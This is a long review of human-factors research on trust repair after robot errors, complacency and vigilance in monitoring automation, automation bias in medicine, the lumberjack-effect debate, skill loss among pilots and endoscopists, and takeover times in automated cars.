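Reported trust in a machine usually falls after it makes a visible mistake. In the two-round maze experiments, people the robot had guided badly reported 53% less trust than those it had guided well. Researchers have tried to restore trust mainly through apologies, explanations, promises and denials. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reports that a review of these four methods found mixed results.

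These methods give people very different amounts of information. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) used several scripts for a robot that had made a delivery mistake. In one, the robot apologised and promised not to repeat the mistake. In another, it explained that a smudge on its cameras had confused it and that a member of staff had cleaned the lens. The apology gives the listener no reason to expect a better delivery next time, while the explanation includes a cause and a repair that somebody could check.

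Apologies have some effect on trust after a robot fails. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) measured people's trust at the start, after a success, after a scripted failure, after an apology and after a short period of reflection. The robot's expressions made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that it was reliable and capable. Trust repair worked better when the robot was delivering something than when it was giving information.

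Reactions also varied with age and outlook. Participants aged 18 to 24 reacted strongly to both success and failure and soon lost the trust that the apology had restored, while those aged 25 to 30 kept it. Optimistic participants accepted a single failure as normal and were largely indifferent to the apology. Pessimistic participants cared more about whether the robot corrected its behaviour.

The timing of a robot's attempt to regain trust also seems to matter. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, Robinette and his colleagues had a robot apologise, promise to do better or give more reasons to trust it. Each method could work if the robot used it when asking people to follow it again, but none worked immediately after the mistake. An apology may be fresher in people's minds if it comes when they are deciding what to do.

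According to research summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies, explanations and promises become less effective at restoring trust as a robot's failures accumulate. A promise can make matters worse, because trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks one than when it fails after a simpler attempt to repair trust. In some conditions, a robot that denied its mistake did worse than one that attempted no repair.

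There is little evidence yet on how the seriousness of a robot's error changes the effect of different kinds of apology. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan an online experiment in which a simulated warehouse robot makes a minor or serious error and then apologises plainly or with a joke. They expect the joke to help after a minor error and to lose its advantage, or even backfire, after a serious one. The paper reports no results.

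### When repairing trust is unsafe

Most of these studies treat recovered trust as a success, but it is one only if people would otherwise trust the machine less than they should. A fall in trust after a mistake may correct earlier overtrust, in which case an apology that restores trust undoes the correction.

Suppose the clerk who thought the software made one error in 5,000 invoices finds a wrong payment and raises his estimate to about one in 1,000, which is correct. He starts checking. If the software then displays a well-written apology that brings his estimate back to one in 5,000, he stops checking and the company loses money again, because the error rate hasn't changed.

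Too much trust is more dangerous when people can't check a robot's directions for themselves. Explanations can persuade people to follow a robot against the crowd, which increases the danger if an evacuation robot is working from an old map. Wagner warns that in the worst case, it could lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

Trust is worth repairing when someone has found and fixed the fault, or when the mistake came from a condition that no longer applies. Leaving people distrustful can also be dangerous, since they may ignore a robot that is correctly directing them away from a burning stairwell. But any attempt to restore trust should include evidence that the problem is gone, such as a successful test after a dirty lens was cleaned. If nobody knows why the machine failed, it is safer to tell people that it may fail again.

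Robinette drew a similar conclusion from the evacuation experiment: "Robots need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted". The 2025 study of robot expressions found that people became less willing to give a robot more work after as few as two errors. It recommends, as a design rule, that repeated errors should automatically make the robot ask a person to confirm its actions or switch to a safer fallback, which would mean closer checking whether or not the user still trusts the robot.

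## Why do people stop watching a machine that usually works?

An overseer can know that a machine sometimes fails, trust it no more than it deserves, and still miss a failure. For example, a guard may be watching security screens at night while software looks for intruders. If the software misses someone climbing the fence, the guard may miss them too because she is writing up her shift report. She may be looking at the screens but noticing less after forty minutes than she did at the start. Or she may see a shape by the fence and take it for a fox, because nobody has climbed over in three years.

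Attention moves to other tasks, vigilance declines with time, and people fail to recognise rare events because they don't expect them. These mechanisms often occur together but call for different remedies. For example, taking away paperwork would help a guard who is busy but not one who is worn out by staring.

### Attention moves to other tasks

The best-known experiment on complacency used a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people work through four 30-minute sessions. Participants manually managed the fuel and did a tracking task, constantly correcting a drifting marker, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

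The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those whose routine kept changing.

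Some of the people in the constant condition had an automated routine that was consistently poor, so the finding is not limited to very reliable machines. Steadiness seems to matter, perhaps because a machine whose performance keeps changing gives its user a reason to keep looking. Reliability matters too. In an experiment by May and colleagues from the same period, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they monitored by hand.

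Detection under constant reliability can be very poor, as it was for both groups in the experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman described earlier.

When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people the monitoring task alone, the effect disappeared. People detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or variable. So the participants could see the failures, and the manual tasks had drawn their attention away. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reviewed later experiments and also concluded that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one.

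Eye-tracking supports this explanation. Metzger and Parasuraman found that operators who missed an automation failure had looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two research teams tried moving that display to the centre of the screen, but people still missed failures. People can look at a display while thinking about something else, so a camera that tracks a driver's eyes cannot show for certain whether the driver is paying attention.

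In the simulation, people had to do the other tasks. A driver using partial automation has to do little besides watch the road, but can easily find other things to do, such as answering a message.

### Vigilance declines with time

A driving experiment suggests that overseers can get worse at spotting problems even when monitoring is their only task. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had people sit in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watch the road for hazards, which is the job that partial automation gives a driver. Participants detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and reacted to them more slowly. They detected 30% fewer at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018).

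Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that the same team later found a similar decline when people had to monitor the automated car itself. An overseer has to notice the car drifting out of its lane as well as hazards ahead of it.

The decline over 40 minutes shows that a driver who follows every rule of partial automation and never picks up a phone can still get worse at overseeing the car during an ordinary commute. It doesn't prove that automation caused the decline, since people who drive by hand get tired too. The timing roughly matches the half-hour limit that Bainbridge took from Mackworth's vigilance studies.

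It is harder to say why people did so well in the flight simulation when monitoring was their only task. A malfunction in a simulated aircraft system has a fixed definition, whereas people have to pick out a road hazard from ordinary traffic that looks much like it. The harder judgement may be more tiring, but the two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to establish that.

Researchers also disagree about why vigilance fades. Some think watching is so dull that people become under-stimulated and stop paying attention. Others think it is hard work that uses up people's capacity to pay attention. Grier et al. (2003) favour the second explanation, arguing that people miss signals because prolonged effort drains them. They cite studies in which people reported worse moods, restlessness, tiredness, sleepiness and headaches as a watch went on. Greenlee and his colleagues' participants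 also rated their drive as demanding and stressful. These reports don't settle the matter, because restlessness and sleepiness could also be signs of boredom.

If watching is tiring, overseers need breaks and shorter shifts, and ordering them to concentrate harder may make things worse. If it is merely dull, a little extra activity might help, although the flight simulation shows that too much would distract them.

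### Failures that people don't expect

Even a well-rested overseer who is watching the machine may not recognise a failure. Someone who has seen a machine work correctly a thousand times has good reason to expect it to work again, and will tend to explain away the first odd result. This is a particular problem when a machine gets worse without any obvious breakdown.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a machine has to deteriorate before people report a problem. It re-analyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In training, participants learned how often the aid was right, either 75% or 90% of the time. They then checked 100 of its judgements one by one and pressed a button if they thought it had got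 worse. Its accuracy had either stayed the same or fallen by 5 or 10 percentage points, and participants received no alert if it had fallen.

People took a long time to notice. With the published estimates put into the researchers' model, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of having reported a 10-point fall after 20 judgements, and an above 90% chance after 100.

Inattention can't explain all of the delay, because 20 judgements don't provide much evidence. An aid that is right 90% of the time makes two errors in 20 on average, and one that is right 80% of the time makes four. But an aid that is still right 90% of the time will make four or more errors in about 13% of runs of 20 by chance, so a sensible person would wait for more evidence before deciding that it had got worse.

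The aid's earlier record also affected how people interpreted its errors. In the model, a typical participant has a 68% chance of having reported a 5-point fall in accuracy from 75% after 100 judgements, but only a 55% chance if the fall was from 90%. Tan and his colleagues suggest that a good record leads people to treat early errors as random. However, people using the more accurate aid were also less likely to report a fall that hadn't happened. When accuracy had not changed, the chance of a mistaken report was about 9% for the aid that was right 90% of the time and about 31% for the one that was right 75% of the time. People with the less accurate aid therefore reported more of the real falls partly because they were readier to say that it had failed.

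These participants checked every judgement and knew they were looking for a decline. Overseers who don't check everything or expect a decline would probably take longer to notice one. The drops in accuracy were also a fixed size, whereas a gradual decline over months could be harder to notice because the early cases would look almost normal. Tan and colleagues recommend showing overseers a summary of the machine's recent performance, so that they can see how errors that seem trivial individually add up.

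### How much checking is enough?

An overseer who doesn't watch a machine constantly can miss hazards. Suppose the overseer glances at the machine every 10 seconds, and a hazard is visible for 4 seconds before it is too late to act. The overseer catches the hazard only if it appears in the 4 seconds before a glance, so the chance of catching it is 4 in 10, or 40%.

The calculation assumes that the hazard is equally likely to appear at any moment in the cycle, that each glance is instantaneous, that the overseer always recognises a visible hazard, and that no alarm or noise draws attention to it. It also assumes that the 4 seconds already allow for reaction time. The answer would be different under other assumptions or with a different pattern of glances.

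| Change to the example | Chance of catching the hazard |
| --- | --- |
| No change | 40% |
| Glances every 5 seconds | 80% |
| Glances every 4 seconds or less | 100% |
| The overseer recognises only 8 in 10 visible hazards | 32% |
| The overseer needs 1.5 of the 4 seconds to react | 25% |
| Glances at random moments, one every 10 seconds on average | 33% |

An overseer who glances every 10 seconds will miss most of these hazards but isn't necessarily complacent. Glancing that often may be the right policy if hazards are very rare and there is other important work to do. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000 to researchers' frequent practice of treating a missed failure, or a slow response to one, as evidence of complacency. Even a person who divides their attention in the best possible way will miss some failures, and it is rational to check a reliable machine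 less often than an unreliable one. On this view, nobody can call an overseer complacent without first saying how much checking would have been right.

Some researchers have accepted this point and tried to define how often people should check. Bahner and colleagues proposed comparing how often people check with an optimal rate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* made this comparison for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and identified the one with the lowest penalty. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, it gave mixed results. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than the others, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

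Surprisingly, the model's best checking strategy was also the same however reliable the automation was. This seems to contradict Moray and Inagaki, as well as the cost-of-checking rule for the invoice clerk. The glancing example shows how this can happen. Each glance covers 4 seconds of the machine's behaviour. If one glance is worth the effort, so is the next, and the overseer should look every 4 seconds. If it isn't, the overseer shouldn't look at all. As the machine becomes more reliable, the right amount of checking therefore stays the same until a glance is no longer worth the effort, and then it drops to zero.

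For real overseers, each extra glance takes them away from something more important than the last one did, so the choice is less clear-cut and it is again reasonable to reduce checking gradually. The right standard therefore depends heavily on the person's other tasks and how serious each kind of mistake is, and two careful researchers could disagree about whether the same person was complacent.

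How much checking is enough also depends on whose risk counts. A driver who looks away gets to read a message, but a pedestrian may suffer most of the harm if the car fails. Looking away might be rational for the driver even when the situation warrants much more checking. Moray and Inagaki are right that misses alone don't prove complacency, but they have not shown that overseers generally check enough. The 1993 result remains a safety problem whether or not it is called complacency, because people who could detect the failures missed them.

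### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something the machine did not flag (an error of omission). *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of this bias, with 19,774 participants in total. Eleven of the studies were about healthcare, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

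Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. An AI system suggested a score for each image, and some of its suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
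| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns shows how strongly the AI's suggestions influenced the radiologists. It overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones presumably raised some scores above what they would have been without the AI. Still, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists made more errors of commission than their colleagues, accepting scores that made the image seem more dangerous than it was. Errors of omission were about equally common at every level of experience. An experiment by Matzen and colleagues, also in the review, may help explain this. People found it harder to notice an AI system's missed targets than its false alarms. A false alarm directs the user to a particular spot, where a skilled person can see that nothing is wrong,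 while a miss gives the user no reason to look anywhere.

Not every study found automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied decisions about whether to end teachers' contracts and found that people followed an algorithm's advice selectively, when it matched their stereotypes about ethnic minorities. Two other studies in the review also found no automation bias and pointed instead to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The most common measure in the review, how often people agreed with wrong advice, cannot show automation bias by itself, because someone who agreed might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can tell whether the advice caused the mistake only by including a comparison group that received no advice.

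In a study by Agudo and colleagues, participants were significantly more likely to go along with an AI's wrong assessment if they saw it before forming their own judgement. Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an answer, including making them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explaining the suggestions did, but people liked them less because they took more effort. Cabitza and colleagues found that even when doctors decided first, they could cling to their first opinion when the AI disagreed, or trust it too much in future when it agreed.

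### What makes people check more carefully?

Expertise can make people less susceptible to automation bias, but experts still make many mistakes. In their review, Romeo and Conti call professional experience the most important protection against automation bias. Another review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. In a study of 30 doctors reading heart traces, wrong automated diagnoses cut accuracy from about 85% to 42% among those training as heart specialists, and from 86% to 27% among the rest.

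Knowing the task seems to protect people from over-relying on a machine. In a study of 210 nurses and doctors assessing wounds, those with better diagnostic skills and specific training in wound care were less likely to accept false recommendations. Knowledge of AI is a less dependable protection. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, while those with very little tended to avoid AI and those with a lot were the most balanced.

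A low opinion of the machine doesn't reliably stop people from relying on it too much either. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice labelled as AI lower in quality than other doctors did, but still relied on it.

Heavy workload makes both problems worse. Complacency occurs only when a person has competing tasks, but automation bias can occur with a single task if the machine's answer is hard enough to check. Giving a hospital doctor fewer duties might therefore reduce complacency without reducing automation bias, because the doctor still couldn't easily tell whether the diagnosis was right. Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to make a final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, though they resisted it more in tasks that involved spatial reasoning. Workload and time pressure also affect somebody approving a long series of actions proposed by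 software.

Managers often try to improve checking by reminding people that they are responsible. Kupfer and colleagues tested this with people using AI recommendations to select job applicants. Stressing their responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly they checked. Telling them about errors the AI might make led them to check more, and those who checked more made better decisions. This one experiment doesn't rule out that responsibility matters when people face real consequences, such as losing a licence. But the result makes sense, because a reminder of responsibility gives people a reason to check but doesn't tell them what to look for.

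Information about errors also has limits. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Practice might even encourage complacency, because people who practise with a machine that works mostly learn that they don't need to watch it.

Letting people experience failures is more promising. Nourani and colleagues varied whether users saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. Users who saw its strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated what it could do. Experts revised their first impressions over time, while novices showed more automation bias. The 1993 flight simulation also suggests that experiencing failures helps, because participants were better at catching the automation's failures when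 its reliability regularly dropped for a time.

Trainers have to decide how many failures to show trainees. In the scratch-inspection experiment, people who had trained with the less reliable aid were quicker to report a small decline, but also more likely to report one that hadn't happened. A trainee who sees ten failures in an afternoon may conclude that the machine is useless and leave it off. Trainers can reduce that risk by staging realistic failures and telling trainees how rare such failures are in normal use.

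## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

A designer can give a machine a small part of a job or nearly all of it. Hospital software might only flag a patient's abnormal symptoms, or it might also make the diagnosis, choose a drug and control the pump that delivers it. When the software does more, the nurse has less to do while it works, but if it fails, the nurse has more to take over and may know less about the patient.

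More automation improves performance and lowers workload when it works, but when it fails, people who had more automation do worse than people who had less. Researchers call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

The proposed cause is a loss of situation awareness, the overseer's knowledge of what is happening in the process, what the machine is doing and what is likely to come next. An overseer with less to do can turn to other work and lose track. For example, a pilot who isn't controlling the altitude may stop noticing it. People also tend to remember what they worked out themselves, so an overseer who no longer chooses the actions may remember less of what led to them.

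Bainbridge had already argued that an operator who only watches is badly placed to take over. The lumberjack effect adds the testable prediction that this problem gets worse as the degree of automation rises.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested this prediction in 2014 by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments had no common scale, so the researchers ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment. Working by hand ranked lowest. A machine that took on a later stage of the work ranked above one that stopped earlier, so software that recommends a treatment ranked above software that only makes a diagnosis. Within a stage, a machine that acted more independently ranked higher.

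They then ranked the results. If the difference between two versions was statistically significant, the better result ranked higher; otherwise, the two tied. They calculated how closely the two rankings matched in each experiment and averaged the scores. A score of +1 means that a measure always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
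| --- | --- | --- |
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | +0.29 |
| Performance on a second task after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |

The best-supported of these results is that more automation helps when the system is working normally. Five of the nine experiments that included a breakdown found that people coped worse after having more automation. The workload result wasn't statistically significant, and two experiments found that more automation made people feel busier. With more automation, awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and didn't change in four.

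The decline was sharpest when the machine began to choose what to do, rather than only gathering and analysing information. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation between the level of automation and normal performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues therefore advised designers who worry about breakdowns to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no safe middle level, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk.

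The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. The boundary is a plausible explanation, since a person who still has to choose must keep up with the situation, but two experiments are a weak basis for a design rule.

Ranks also don't show the size of an effect. An operator who needs an extra second after a breakdown can get the same rank as one who needs an extra minute. The meta-analysis can therefore show that more automation tends to make breakdowns harder to handle, but not how much harder.

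### The test with nuclear operators

Most of the people in the 18 experiments were students doing laboratory tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who had spent years running realistic simulator studies of industrial control rooms, doubted that the results applied to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they picked out the four experiments without student participants. With more automation, airline pilots in one experiment performed better in normal operation, while military personnel planning drone routes in another performed worse. The other two experiments showed no difference. None of the three that measured awareness found an effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, tested a breakdown, and it found no effect either.

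Jamieson and Skraaning also had "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method could support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness. They didn't spell these out, but one weakness is that an experiment with few participants will often miss a real difference, which the method then records as a tie. The four professional studies are therefore weaker evidence against the lumberjack effect than they first appear, because the drone study had only six participants. Its zeros may mean that more automation made no difference or that the study was too small to detect one.

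The two researchers then reported their own experiment in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked in a full simulator of a nuclear power station's control room, using software that guided them through operating procedures. They used four degrees of automation, from running the procedure by hand to having the software do most of it.

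Each run began with a routine test of the pressure-relief valves, which took the crew about half an hour. One valve stuck open. The researchers then added a disturbance, such as a leak, and later an automatic shutdown of the reactor. Both events brought the pressure-relief system back into use, and each time the crew had to close a second valve quickly to make up for the stuck one.

More automation didn't make the crews significantly worse at handling the failure, and it didn't produce the predicted drop in workload. Their awareness scores rose with more automation, although the lumberjack effect predicts that they should fall.

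### Was it a proper test?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where "DOA" means degree of automation, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues objected mainly that the study had tested a stuck valve rather than a failure of the software guiding the crew, which neither broke down nor gave bad advice. Software that helps people manage faults could well help with a stuck valve, and the more it does, the more it might help.

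They also questioned the awareness scores. After each run, crew members rated the importance of various readings, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' judgements. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. This objection seems strong, because a crew that has to act needs to know the position.

The study also didn't measure performance in normal operation, so it couldn't compare the benefits of automation there with its drawbacks when things went wrong. Eight crews might have been too few to reveal a difference. The crews also said that more automation left them further out of the loop, and Wickens and colleagues thought these reports deserved more weight.

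Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To answer the objection that they had too little data, they added two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or performance. They put the chance of detecting an effect in the larger data set at 94%, although that figure depends on the size of effect assumed. They later said that the crews' impressions might reflect unfamiliarity with the software or a dislike of automation. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why the same crews felt worse with more automation, unless their dislike also grew.

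The larger data set weakens the complaint about sample size, but it doesn't fix the problems with the awareness scores or supply the missing measure of normal performance. The study is therefore decent evidence that highly automated procedures didn't make these crews worse at handling a stuck valve, but poor evidence that their awareness improved.

### What counts as an automation failure?

In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson widened the argument about the valve, claiming that researchers had defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. The narrow definition counts only cases where the automatic function itself stops or goes wrong. The broad one counts anything the machine does that surprises its user, which makes it hard to say what an experiment has tested.

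One proposal divides automation failures into three groups. In the simplest, a single automatic function breaks, for example because it loses power. A "systemic" failure results from how the parts work together, as in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where faulty sensor readings led software to push the aircraft's nose down. In the third group, people can't follow what the machine is doing, for example because it changes mode without making this clear.

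Fifteen commentaries appeared alongside the proposal. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to extend it to failures in whole systems of several people and several machines. Skraaning and Jamieson objected that a definition covering every bad outcome is no use for designing an experiment.

Under their wider definition, the stuck valve was a fair test, because the software couldn't continue its procedure while the valve was open and the crew had to step in. One commentator who otherwise defended the lumberjack effect accepted that many real failures are of this kind. Drivers would probably agree, since they have to take over whether the lane paint has worn away or the car's camera has broken.

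Experimenters have mostly tested a narrow range of failures. A review of 164 driving studies, discussed in the 2024 exchange, found only two that used systemic failures. Many of the others used similar takeover situations, so even consistent results might not apply to the failures drivers actually meet.

Accident records cover real failures, but they can't show on their own whether more automation makes failures harder to handle. The same defender of the lumberjack effect reviewed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation and judged that 58% involved pilots who had lost awareness of the situation. This shows that professionals lose awareness outside the laboratory, but not that more automation makes it more likely, because the list leaves out all the flights on which automation helped or the crew coped.

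The two sides agree on more than their exchanges suggest. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis supports predictions about simple work. Wickens and colleagues accept that few of its experiments involved real operators, and that whether the effect applies to complex real work is an open question. Both want more experiments with professionals in realistic settings, but they disagree about what designers should assume in the meantime.

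The student experiments are probably a better guide to how car drivers will cope with a failure than the success of licensed reactor crews. A reactor crew has years of training, written procedures and colleagues in the room, while a driver may have none of these.

### Loss of skill

When a person takes over badly from an automated system, it can be hard to tell whether they have lost awareness of the situation or the skill to handle it. Awareness can slip within minutes, and an overseer may recover it by looking at the right displays, whereas skill fades over weeks or years. A person who has lost the skill can understand the situation fully and still not know what to do.

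In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly ordinary and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about.

Most of the pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the thinking that manual flight requires: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

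This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected operators' manual skills to fade without use. It doesn't refute her, because the pilots had learned to fly by hand before they came to rely on automation and still did some manual flying. Because the study tested each pilot at only one point in their career, it also can't show how well the same pilots would have reasoned without years of automation, or whether mind-wandering caused the poor reasoning.

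*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares doctors' performance before and after four centres in Poland introduced AI to help them find growths in the bowel. The system marks suspicious spots on the video while the doctor moves the camera. The comparison covers only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

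Before, doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. That is about 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every 1,000, though the data are consistent with a true fall of anywhere between 16 and 105.

The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall. But the patients were different in the two periods, and something else may have changed in the clinics, such as how busy they were. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that can't rule out other differences.

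The result also doesn't fully support the word "deskilling" in the title. Three months is a short time for an expert to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the system to mark a spot, and so searched less carefully when it was off. If so, they had lost a habit of attention, which they might recover much faster than a skill. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by showing the doctors still images of adenomas and checking whether they recognised them as well as before.

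### Does manual practice help?

Bainbridge recommended regular practice as a remedy for fading skill. These two studies suggest that what people practise matters as much as how often. A pilot who switches off the autopilot on a clear day but leaves the map display on is practising steering, the skill that pilots had retained best in the simulator. To practise the weaker skills, pilots would work out their position without the map, plan the next step themselves and diagnose a faulty instrument.

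The Polish doctors still did many colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, but their results fell anyway, so mixing assisted and unassisted work may not be enough to maintain people's skills. One reason may be that the work gave the doctors so little feedback. A pilot who drifts off course can see the error on the instruments, but a doctor who misses an adenoma usually sees no sign of the mistake. Doctors might gain more from unassisted practice if they later reviewed the recording with the AI switched on to see what they had missed.

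If the AI helps doctors find adenomas, switching it off during real examinations so that they can practise means that some patients get a worse examination. Practising in a simulator avoids this.

Manual practice helps much less with awareness. A pilot who recently flew by hand can still lose track of what the autopilot is doing. People in a practice session also know that they are about to take control, whereas the first failure in real use is a surprise. In experiments, people often detect the first failure poorly and do better with later ones. Unannounced failures in a simulator are more like real ones, if they are rare enough that people stop expecting them.

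## How long does it take a person to take back control, and how should control pass?

Taking back control takes time, even for someone who has kept the skill. Most of the research is about cars. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres every second, so a driver who needs three seconds to put down a phone and find the wheel has travelled 90 metres before taking control.

Takeover time runs from the takeover request, or from a critical event if there is no request, to the person's first deliberate control input. The time budget starts at the same moment and ends when the machine reaches a situation it can't handle, such as a crashed lorry in the lane or the end of the lane markings. Problems arise when a driver's takeover time uses up most of the time budget.

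### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading a magazine in a conditionally automated car when the car detects roadworks it can't handle and signals her to take over.

| Step | What the driver does | What can delay it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing | Hears, sees or feels the request | Headphones, or a request that consists only of a light |
| Looking | Moves her eyes from the page to the road and mirrors | A page held low, far from the windscreen |
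| Understanding | Works out that her lane is closing and where the other cars are | Heavy traffic |
| Choosing | Decides whether to brake or change lanes | Several possible responses |
| Moving | Puts the magazine down and gets her hands and feet to the controls | Full hands, or a twisted posture |
| Acting | Makes her first deliberate steering or braking input | Waiting on purpose, if there is time to spare |
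| Stabilising | Settles the car on a steady course at a safe speed | A first input that was too sharp |

Takeover time ends when the driver acts, which many experimenters define as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way down.

The steps overlap, because a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong. A review by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, describes an experiment that compared playing Tetris on a mounted tablet with listening to an audiobook. The Tetris players first looked at the road about two seconds later than the listeners. But they touched the wheel and switched off the automation about as soon as the listeners did, so they had less time to look at the road before taking control.

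Noticing can take longest of all when the request is easy to miss. In another experiment in the review, some drivers busy with a visual task were very slow to notice a purely visual request. The time it took for 95% of drivers to react rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds.

How long drivers take to get back to the controls depends heavily on what they were doing. In a test on real roads, a hidden person drove a car that participants believed was driving itself. Participants who had been rummaging in a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds on average to take over, compared with 3 to 3.6 seconds for those who hadn't turned round. In a simulator, drivers with both hands in a bag were about 0.7 seconds slower when they had to change lanes but no slower when they had to stop, presumably because their feet were free.

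### Speed and quality

Takeover time measures how quickly a driver acted but not how well. A driver who swerves into the next lane after 1.5 seconds has a shorter takeover time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes after three seconds. To measure takeover quality, researchers record things like how close the car came to a collision, how hard the driver braked and how well the car kept to its lane.

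A task done before a takeover can make a driver perform worse without measurably slowing the takeover. In one of the experiments that Jarosch and colleagues review, drivers who had been watching a video or reading the news on the car's central display took over as fast as drivers doing nothing, but steered worse. In another, a demanding visual search task had no significant effect on takeover time, but drivers doing it crashed more often.

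Researchers haven't agreed on how to score the quality of a takeover. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) counted 38 indicators, some of which conflict. For example, a driver who brakes very hard to keep well clear of the car in front scores well on distance from a collision but poorly on comfort, and could also surprise the driver behind.

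### What makes takeovers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of takeover times. It covers 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, which gave 520 mean takeover times, one for each group of people in each condition. These means averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of that range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. In one experiment, people had to brake as soon as they saw a bright red stop sign, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, the car gave a 60-second countdown, and people took about 20 seconds because nothing required them to hurry.

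It is more informative to compare conditions within the same experiment, where most other things stay equal.

| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around* | +0.49 s |
| Reading or watching something without holding it | +0.29 s |
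| A request that the driver could anticipate* | −0.54 s |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
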